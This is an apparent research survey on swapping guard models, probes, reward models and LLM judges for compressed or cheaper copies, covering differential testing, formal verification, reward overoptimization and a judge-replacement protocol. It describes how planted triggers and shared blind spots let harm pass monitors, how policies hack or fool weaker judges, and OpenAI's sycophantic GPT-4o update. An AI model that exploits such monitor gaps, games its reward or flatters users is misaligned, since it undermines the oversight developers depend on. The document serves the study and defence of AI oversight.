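All these methods need some signal that an input is close to one that causes a disagreement, and a deliberately planted fault may not give one. Suppose an attacker tampers with the replacement's training data so that the replacement passes any request containing a particular sequence of three words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion such sequences, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 2,700 years. If the scores don't change until the whole sequence is present, a fitness function can't guide the search.

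Pei and colleagues measured how their search slows down as two networks become more alike. They trained pairs of digit classifiers on 60,000 images, with a chosen number of differences between the two training sets. With 10,000 differences, the search took an average of 257 steps to find an input on which the networks disagreed. With 100 it took 616, and with a single difference it found nothing in 1,000 steps. The networks in that last pair may not disagree on any input, but a failed search can't prove it. Large-scale tampering is easier to detect. When they labelled 30% of one network's training images of the digit 9 as 1, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images using its disagreements with a network trained on the correct labels.

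Mistakes that both components make are a more basic problem, since differential testing needs at least one component to be right. Pei and colleagues consider this limit minor because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But a distilled student isn't independent of its teacher, and a quantized copy is even less so. Independent training may not help much anyway. Wang and colleagues report that VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of 7,500 especially difficult photographs.

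A third component, from another developer and trained on different labels, can help find harmful exchanges that the original and the replacement both miss. The tester runs it on the exchanges that both passed, and reviewers label whatever it flags. In the example of 10 million exchanges, ten harmful ones got past both. If the third component catches half of those and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers will find five shared misses among about 10,000 flags. That is a lot of labelling for five cases, but a random sample of the same size would very probably contain none.

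People should make the final decision, not a majority vote of the three components. Pei and colleagues used majority votes to label new training images, which is reasonable when the voters are independent. With an original, its distilled copy and one outsider, the first two would outvote the third on the cases the tester is looking for. If all three components pass a harmful request in every wording the tester tries, comparing them will not reveal the harm. Someone would have to recognise it by reading the exchange or learning of its consequences.

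## Can equivalence be proved instead of tested?

A search can find disagreements, but it can't show that none are left. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that formal verification establishes a property for every input in a stated region, while a test checks only one input. Researchers have proved that compressed copies of small networks stay close to their originals over regions with far more inputs than anyone could run. Guard models are still too large for such proofs, but some activation probes are small enough.

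### What can be proved about two networks

Let f be the original, g the replacement and X a set of inputs. Verifiers try to prove one of three properties:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every x in X, each output of g is within ε of the same output of f.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every x in X, f and g give their highest score to the same class.
- **δ-Top-1 equivalence:** f and g have the same top class for every x in X to which f gives a probability of at least δ for its top class. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, introduced this property.

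Two networks can be ε-equivalent and still make different decisions, because a tiny change can reverse a near tie. A lemma in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that the decision can't change where the gap between the original's top two outputs is larger than 2ε, because each output moves by at most ε. For a guard with two outputs, a probability of δ corresponds to a gap of ln(δ/(1 − δ)) between the raw scores, which is about 2.2 for 90%. If a proof shows that compression moves each raw score by no more than 1.09, the compressed guard keeps every decision the original made with at least 90% confidence.

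### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The verifier starts with a range of values for each input, then calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value.

A simple verifier could compute each network's output range separately and subtract the results, but this would ignore that both networks receive the same input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, illustrate this with f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting the separate ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1, although the true difference is never more than 0.1.

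ReluDiff instead analyses both networks in step and keeps a range for the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. Suppose a neuron receives a in the original and a + d in the copy, and compression changes the weight from w to w + e. The difference after multiplying by the weights is

(w + e)(a + d) − wa = (w + e)d + ea.

The term (w + e)d carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and ea is the new difference from the changed weight. ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge it.

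An invented network with two neurons shows the whole calculation. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and

h₁ = max(0, 2.1x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), score = h₁ − h₂.

Compression rounds the 2.1 to 2. Bounded separately, the original's score lies between −2 and 2.1 and the copy's between −2 and 2, so the difference could be anything from −4.1 to 4. Following the difference gives a much tighter answer:

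1. The weighted sum in the first neuron changes by −0.1x₁, which is between −0.1 and 0.
2. After ReLU, the change is still between −0.1 and 0.
3. The second neuron doesn't change.
4. The score therefore changes by between −0.1 and 0.

This bound is exact, since the score falls from 1.1 to 1.0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The copy can still make a different decision. If the component flags scores of 0.5 or more, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.28 scores 0.54 in the original and 0.44 in the copy. But the proof guarantees that the copy flags everything the original scores at 0.6 or more.

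Bounds for larger networks are looser. When a neuron's range includes both positive and negative values, the verifier has to allow for both behaviours of ReLU, and the resulting error grows in later layers. The verifier can split the input region in two and analyse each half, repeating this until it has proved every piece or runs out of time. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the error by using bounds that vary with the input and letting errors from early layers partly cancel. In the paper's example, a network with four hidden neurons has its weights rounded to whole numbers. Analysing the two networks separately bounds the change in output between −21.83 and 21.12, ReluDiff between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff between −1.65 and 1.18.

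### What the verifiers have proved

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff were tested on networks whose weights had been cut from 32 bits to 16. Some of these networks advise pilots on avoiding collisions, using five inputs such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The largest classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has four layers of 1,024 neurons. The table gives the total time for each set of problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

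| Tool | Network | Input region | Tolerance ε | Proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReluDiff | Collision avoidance, 300 neurons | Set ranges of the five inputs | 0.05 | 123 of 142 | 13 hours |
| NeuroDiff | Collision avoidance, 300 neurons | Set ranges of the five inputs | 0.05 | All | 35 minutes |
| ReluDiff | Digits, 4,096 neurons | Every pixel within 3 grey levels of an image | 1 | 22 of 100 | 39 hours |
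| ReluDiff | Digits, 4,096 neurons | Any values for 3 pixels of an image | 1 | 100 of 100 | 5 minutes |
| NeuroDiff | Digits, 4,096 neurons | Any values for 24 pixels of an image | 1 | 99 of 100 | 2.2 hours |
| NeuroDiff | Digits, 4,096 neurons | Any values for 27 pixels of an image | 1 | 83 of 100 | 14 hours |

Each proof lets 24 pixels take any of 256 grey levels, so it covers about 6 × 10⁵⁷ images. But Teuber and colleagues point out that NeuroDiff bounds only one output, usually the score of the predicted class. Another digit's score could overtake it, so these proofs don't guarantee that the two networks make the same decision. This wouldn't matter for a reward model or a probe, which has only one score.

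Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020) took a different approach and gave the problem to a general-purpose solver. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the standard encoding, which represents each ReLU, y = max(0, x), with a variable d that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Md, y ≤ x + M(1 − d).

Here M is a number larger than |x| can ever be. Setting d to 1 forces y to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces y to be 0. The solver then looks for an input on which the two networks differ by more than the tolerance, or choose different classes. This avoids the approximations of interval analysis, but two 300-neuron networks together need 600 of the d variables, which have 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete,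 so a method that was fast for every pair of networks would also quickly solve a large class of other hard problems.

Teuber and colleagues compared the solver with their own tool, VeryDiff, on collision-avoidance networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons pruned. The comparison covered 306 equivalence claims, with a limit of two minutes each. The solver proved 16 and found counterexamples to 3. VeryDiff proved 150 and found counterexamples to 153, so half of the claims were false.

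VeryDiff also tracks the difference between the networks, which raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs on digit networks from 23 to 352 but didn't help with Top-1 equivalence. When the original's top two classes are almost tied, a very small difference could reverse their order. The confidence condition in δ-Top-1 equivalence solves this problem by limiting the comparison to inputs where the original's top class has a lead, which the difference would have to overcome.

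Teuber and colleagues tried the new property on networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, which have 16 inputs and 40 to 160 hidden neurons. They pruned and briefly retrained these networks. The regions covered inputs up to 3 standard deviations from the average, rather than small changes to one example. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 of 1,600 problems and found counterexamples in 1,427, though some of the pruned networks had also lost much of their accuracy. One proof at 90% confidence, for a network with 40 hidden neurons, took 300 seconds. Other proofs held only at 99.99999% confidence, which may cover very few inputs or none.

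### The largest proofs by 2026

The digit network with 4,096 neurons and about 4 million weights still appears to be the largest for which anyone has proved that a compressed copy stays close to the original over a whole region of inputs. Newer research has mostly improved the methods on similar networks. For example, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a single network, and its benchmarks are again collision avoidance, digits and other small images.

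*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement by proving that the copy is within ε of the original on at least a chosen share of the region. Li, Song and Li consider it wasteful to reject an efficient copy over a few rare exceptions. For a safety component, though, a guarantee for 99% of a region allows the copy to fail on every dangerous input in it, if those inputs fill less than 1% of the region.

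*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves a different kind of result for a language model with 7 billion parameters. It selects 27,550 weights in the model's output layer and shows that flipping the signs of any combination of them changes a required prediction with a probability of at most 0.26%. That probability is an average over texts, bounded using a sample of 8,192, so the result has the same weakness on rare inputs as any other statistical test.

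### Does TinyBERT keep BERT's confidence?

In *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2024) applied an idea from program verification to BERT, a language model that social media platforms use to screen posts. In black-box equivalence checking of compilers, a tool runs two versions of a program on test inputs, guesses how their variables are related, then proves that the relation holds for all inputs. Vengertsev and Sherman carried out only the testing step.

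The original model, or teacher, had 109 million parameters, and the TinyBERT students distilled from it had 67 million and 14.5 million. The property holds if σ, the root mean square difference between the teacher's and student's confidence, is at most 0.05 over the training inputs on which they chose the same label.

The smaller student failed on all six language tasks. The larger one passed on three, and on the other three after the researchers adjusted the training settings. They also prove that a low enough distillation loss guarantees the property, but only on the training set. On held-out data, the larger student's σ was at most 0.05 on only one task, judging the sentiment of film reviews. On the other five it ranged from 0.055 to 0.093, even after the adjustments.

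The measure is also lenient. If the student's confidence in a two-class task fell from 100% to 50% on one input in a hundred and nothing else changed, σ would still be only 0.05. The measure also excludes inputs on which the student reverses the teacher's label, although these would be the most important ones for a guard model.

### What stands in the way for guard models

Llama Guard 3-1B has about 250 times as many weights as the digit network, and its 8-billion-parameter relative has about 2,000 times as many. Llama Guard's attention layers also multiply activations by one another, which the ReLU methods above don't handle. Following the difference between two networks also requires matching their neurons. A verifier can fill in pruned neurons with zeros, but a distilled student with its own architecture may have no neurons that correspond to the original's.

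Even for small networks, the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verifiers that account for this rounding and finds that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the limit of what these verifiers can handle.

Text has no obvious equivalent of "every pixel within 3 grey levels". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier could allow small changes to those numbers, but most of the resulting points wouldn't correspond to any token. A paraphrase or translation of the same request could also fall far outside the allowed changes. Checking every text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10⁶⁵⁴ texts of 128 tokens.

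A compressed guard will almost certainly disagree with its original on some text, which would make equivalence over all text false and impossible to prove. Limiting the claim to harmful text would require a formal description of harm, and anyone who had one could use it as the classifier. The confidence condition partly avoids this problem by using the original as the specification. A developer could try to prove that the replacement flags everything the original flags with at least 90% confidence. The replacement could still catch more than the original, but it would have to repeat the original's confident false alarms, and the proof wouldn't cover harm that the original misses.

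### Where a proof could still help

A linear activation probe is simple enough to verify by hand. Its score is a weighted sum of the activations x, so changing the weights from w to w′ changes the score by (w′ − w)·x. The size of this change is at most the length of w′ − w times the length of x.

Suppose the probe reads 4,000 activations, which the developer first rescales to a length of √4,000, and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.0001. The score then changes by at most

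(0.0001 × √4,000) × √4,000 = 0.4.

If the probe flags inputs at a probability of 90% or more, the rounded copy will flag everything the original scored at 94% or more. Because the rescaling applies to every input, this holds for any text in any language, including jailbreaks nobody has tried yet. For a probe with a small hidden layer, a developer could use a tool such as VeryDiff, although the region would be harder to split with thousands of inputs than with CERN's 16.

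Proofs can also help when the weights stay the same and only the software changes. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether implementations of a model in different frameworks perform the same computation, which would be useful to a developer moving an unchanged guard model to a cheaper serving system.

The guarantee for the rounded probe depends on both versions receiving the same activations. If the developer also compresses or updates the model that the probe monitors, the activations x change, and the proof would have to cover that model too.

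## What happens when a model is trained against a replacement reward model?

Unlike a guard model or a probe, a reward model influences which responses it scores later, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those it scores too highly. A replacement can therefore agree with the original on almost everything the model being trained writes at the start of training and disagree on much of what it writes at the end.

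### How training finds a rare error

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is harmful in a way that the original scores low, and that the replacement scores it above all others. The replacement picks such a response whenever at least one of the n candidates is of this kind, which has a probability of

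1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The chance that a sample of n responses includes at least one on which the two reward models differ is 0.1% for n = 1, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. A test on randomly drawn responses would show the models differing on one response in 1,000, whatever n the developer later uses. A monitor with the same fault would still wrongly pass about one response in 1,000, unless people learned to exploit it.

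Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the weights of the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. If the penalty has weight λ, the ideal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and r(y) is its reward. Suppose ordinary responses all score 0 and the overrated kind, which starts with a probability of 0.1%, scores 1. With λ = 1, its probability rises only to 0.27%. With λ = 0.2 it rises to 13%, and with λ = 0.1 to 96%. The same error can therefore be harmless in a cautious training run and ruinous in a more aggressive one.

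Reward model benchmarks are weak evidence of what happens when a model is trained against a replacement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that these benchmarks contain responses from many sources, whereas in training the reward model scores only responses that the current policy generates. Benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the policy's responses differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

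The original's success in an earlier training run is also limited evidence that it will work in a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies reward functions that worked for the policy trained alongside them but fail to train a new policy from scratch. A fair comparison therefore starts two training runs from the same new policy, one using the original and the other using the replacement.

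### Smaller reward models under pressure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding experiment on this problem. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were, in effect, distilled replacements for the gold model that had learned only from its choices.

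Gao and colleagues then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score went on rising. Two formulas described the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly with n. The coefficient α describes how much the gold score rises per unit of distance before the proxy's errors begin to matter, and β describes how quickly those errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

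With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. As an invented example, suppose the original reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, for a gain of 1. If the replacement has the same α but β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 1, or about six candidates, for a gain of 0.5. A developer who switches to the replacement but keeps using 150 candidates gets no gain, because α/β is 2 for the replacement.

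In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, while in reinforcement learning α hardly depended on their size. Training against a smaller replacement should therefore be shorter or gentler. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

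The errors themselves are of at least two kinds. If a proxy's score X + Z is the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, each point gained on the proxy is worth on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold score. Noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance would waste a fifth of the gain. But this share is constant, so noise of this sort slows progress without ever reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike any the proxy learned from. A proxy may have learned, for example, that longer answers are better, and continue to reward length long after it has stopped helping.

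They also found weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If that holds generally, a careful test on fixed comparisons would help predict how a replacement behaves in training. But all the proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so a pruned or quantized copy might behave differently.

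Replacing a reward model can also help. Developers sometimes train a new one partway through a run, using fresh labels on the policy's latest responses. If a run of total length d uses k reward models in succession, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same throughout, and left testing it to future work.

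The gold model is correct by definition in these experiments. In practice, the original reward model has errors of its own, so a fall in its score can mean that the policy has stopped exploiting them. The policies also weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expect that their formulas may not hold for policies that are.

### What later experiments changed

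Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with these methods, and that it follows the same formula as in reinforcement learning, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let it choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

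√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. They also prove that no method can beat this rate in a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards.

Extra data gives surprisingly little protection, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. The formula also guides how long to train, since K should grow in step with log M. A developer who trains a replacement on a tenth of the original's comparisons should lower the KL limit by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well in some tests. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, so they don't show that the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

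Language models now often supply the reward by acting as judges, and smaller judges tend to be easier to fool. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examined 12 pairings of a judge with a policy. The better a judge separated right from wrong answers before training, the less deeply the policy ended up fooling it (a rank correlation of −0.69). The interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, because there were so few pairings, and the results don't separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from the effect of its lead over the policy.

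In *RANGER* (2026), which trains an agent to search networks of linked information, replacing a 24-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion one lowered the agent's quality below that of an existing method. Using a 128-billion one instead improved quality only slightly. The smallest judge also gave the highest rewards, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the worst of the three runs was going best.

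A larger judge doesn't always train a better policy, however. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer science questions, using each of two judges that check answers against a list of criteria. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts, and the other was a linear probe on the internal states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.594 with the large judge and to 0.643 with the probe. The large judge also took 10.7 times as long to compute its rewards.

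The probe was also more accurate than the large judge on a fixed set of answers, with an F1 averaged over both verdicts of 0.835 against 0.609. The probe was trained on criterion labels from GPT-4o, whereas the large judge had no training for the task. The result shows that a specialized judge can outperform a general one that needs more compute, but not that a low-compute copy of a good judge is safe to train against.

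Changes to the training method may also make up for a weaker judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics performed as well with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and the paper's method as with a 4-billion-parameter judge without it. However, the method took up most of the time saved by using the smaller judge, so training took 84 minutes instead of 88.

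### Measuring the distance between two reward models

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict regret from the two reward models alone. Regret is how much reward, as scored by the original, a developer loses by training a policy on the replacement instead.

A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose the original scores responses between 0 and 1, and the replacement gives identical scores except for one response in 1,000, which the original scores 0 and the replacement scores 2. The average error is 0.002, but the policy that maximizes the replacement's score always gives that response, so its regret is the largest possible. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a test set can only show that a reward function is accurate on the test's own distribution, and optimization necessarily moves away from it. The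 paper adds that two reward functions can give similar scores but have opposite preferences. If the original's rewards are all close to zero, reversing the sign of every one barely changes the scores but reverses the ranking.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores harmless differences. They consider agents that move from state to state, with a reward R(s, a, s′) for going from s to s′ by action a. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. EPIC removes them by replacing each reward with

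R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over random states S and S′ and random actions A. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, γ can be 0, and the adjustment reduces to subtracting the average reward for that prompt. EPIC is then the correlation between the remaining scores, put on a different scale.

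Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the original's rewards. K is a coverage constant, large enough that K times the test frequency of any transition is at least its frequency under the best policy for either reward function. This constant is the weak point for safety. Suppose the original's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the replacement adds 5 points to one response in 1,000. The correlation is 0.988 and the EPIC distance about 0.08, which looks reassuring. But a policy that learns to give only the overrated kind makes it 1,000 times as common as in the test, so K is at least 1,000. The bound on regret is then more than 1,200 standard deviations, which rules out nothing.

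Another limit of EPIC is that it averages over random combinations of states and actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. For a language model, the equivalent would be scoring answers paired with the wrong prompts. Researchers still use EPIC. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to show that fine-tuning reward models that judge images brought them closer to the true reward in simulated tasks.

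Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC's bound because it doesn't compare the regret with the range of rewards that policies could earn. Their STARC distances also remove differences that don't matter given how the environment works, and then rescale the rewards before comparing them. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. If a developer changes any policy for another that the replacement rates at least as high, the loss according to the original is at most

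U × (the original's range over all policies) × STARC distance

for some constant U. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some change of policy would do real damage.

In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, with 32 states and four actions, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions, when the true distance is 0, though the estimates still put the reward functions in the right order. Testers of language models would have to estimate the distance from sampled responses, where rare responses have little effect on the estimate, so U would have to be very large for the same reason as K.

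Training a policy on the replacement is more informative, but it can still miss differences between the two reward models. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. A policy trained on either set of preferences chooses A. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy trained on the learned reward chooses C, the user's least preferred option. Likewise, two reward models can produce policies that do equally well on the training prompts but behave differently on other prompts.

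### A protocol for replacing a safety judge

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested a change of judge both on fixed examples and in training. Jev is a commercial model that answers a fixed question, such as whether a response is harmful, with a probability p and no text. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. In a cascade, only verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a stronger judge, so the dangerous errors are confident misses. The study proposes four stages of checks:

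1. Before training, the team fixes the wording of the question and the confidence threshold. It chooses the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples. For Jev this was 0.93.
2. On a larger set of human-labelled responses, the team checks whether the judge's errors are mostly misses or false alarms, and whether other guard models make the same ones. It also tests whether adding a claim of safety to a harmful response changes the verdict, and compares a new version of the judge with the old one.
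3. The team trains a policy with the judge as its reward and measures the passed-harm rate, the share of responses to harmful prompts that are confident misses. If the rate falls significantly between the first 50 steps and steps 150 to 299, the judge passes. If it rises significantly, harm is escaping past the judge and the team needs another judge or another form of reward. Any other result goes to the fourth stage, as does a significant rise according to a second reference model.
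4. Two people label 200 responses from the end of training.

After a version update, the team repeats the second and third stages and keeps the old threshold if it still meets the rule. Choosing a new threshold for Jev's update would have loosened the check, lowering the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of only one or two examples. After a full replacement, the team repeats all four stages. Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule before the study and drew the other criteria from its results, so the protocol still needs to be tested on a judge that wasn't used to develop it.

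Jev's update from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 shows that a replacement can agree closely with the original and still keep its faults. Lee and colleagues ran both versions on 4,324 examples, which cost 14 cents for the new version. The verdicts agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of examples, depending on the dataset. In the main set of 267 harmful responses, the old version had 30 confident misses and the new one had 29. Neither had any confident false alarms. The new version therefore still let through 11% of the harmful responses, and Lee and colleagues could see this only by checking its verdicts against human labels.

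Switching to a different product might not have helped either. At a comparable threshold, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the same 30 responses, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors had been independent, the overlap with Llama Guard 3 would have been about three.

### The same judge with a different reward

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used GRPO, sampling eight responses to each prompt and making those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward for a response to a harmful prompt was Jev's probability that the response was harmless. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, measured the remaining harm but did not affect the rewards.

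By Qwen3Guard's labels, the passed-harm rate fell in all 11 runs that used this reward, and the drop was significant in seven. In one Llama run, the share of harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, and the passed-harm rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed grew from 14% to 18% of all harmful responses, because training reduced the harm Jev detected by a larger proportion than the harm it missed.

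They then changed the reward in two ways. In one version, they rounded Jev's probability that a response was harmless to 1 or 0. In the other, they used WildGuard's unrounded probability instead. The table gives results for Llama, with two runs of each kind. The last column is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model complied with at the end of training. Before training, it was 28.7%.

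| Reward | Passed harm, per Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, per gpt-oss | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev, probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% | 4.0% |
| Jev, probability | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% | 15.3% |
| Jev, rounded | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% | 16.3% |
| Jev, rounded | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% | 4.0% |
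| WildGuard, probability | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% | 6.3% |

Rounding doesn't change any decision at the 50% threshold, so the rounded judge is a perfect replacement for the original by the standard of identical decisions. Yet training against it significantly increased the passed-harm rate in both runs, as measured by Qwen3Guard. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would have accepted the rounded judge, because the model complied with far fewer requests than before training.

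The rise may be partly because rounding discards most of the information in the reward. GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all eight responses earn the same reward, which happened for 92% of the harmful prompts with the rounded reward and 70% to 75% with the probability. When the rounded rewards did differ, they differed by much more, so the adjustments were rare but large. Lee and colleagues don't establish that this caused the rise. They tried the rounded reward only on Llama, and a later analysis found a significant increase only for medical and mental-health prompts. Still, a cheaper judge that returns only a verdict instead of a probability is worth testing in training, even if its verdicts match the original's.

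With WildGuard as the judge, the conclusion depends on which reference model is right. Passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but according to gpt-oss's labels it rose in both runs, significantly in one. Most of the responses behind that rise begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. Of 310 such responses late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. Harmfulness scores on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, ended above the starting model's in both runs, which supports the gpt-oss result, but the HarmBench results count against it. No person checked these responses, so the result suggests that WildGuard may have failed but doesn't prove it.

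Two human annotators checked responses from two of the runs that used Jev's probability, and they agreed with each other even less than the two reference models did. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for the annotators and 0.56 to 0.62 for the reference models. Of 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". The true level of passed harm may therefore be a seventh to a ninth of the level estimated from the reference models' labels.

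In all, the final labels marked ten confidently passed responses as harmful, but none of the ten was called harmful by both annotators. When Lee and colleagues gave the ten to two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one. Even the strongest judges may miss the same harms, or the ten may be borderline cases that the frontier models were right to pass. A larger audit with more annotators could show which explanation is correct.

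The study also can't isolate the effect of the version update on training, because all the Llama runs used Jev 1.13.0 and all the Qwen runs used 1.14.0. The first two rows of the table differ only in the random seed, but one model complied with 4.0% of HarmBench requests and the other with 15.3%. One training run with the original and one with the replacement would therefore be far too few to tell a worse judge from bad luck. More runs are affordable at this scale, since each took about six hours on one graphics processor and cost up to $2.20 in judge fees.

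### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to a change in the reward used in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

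OpenAI doesn't say how it weighted the reward signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary reward model. Suppose that model scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the feedback counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. Once the feedback counts for more than about 29%, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model being trained towards it. Testing the primary reward model on its own would reveal nothing wrong, because that model hasn't changed.

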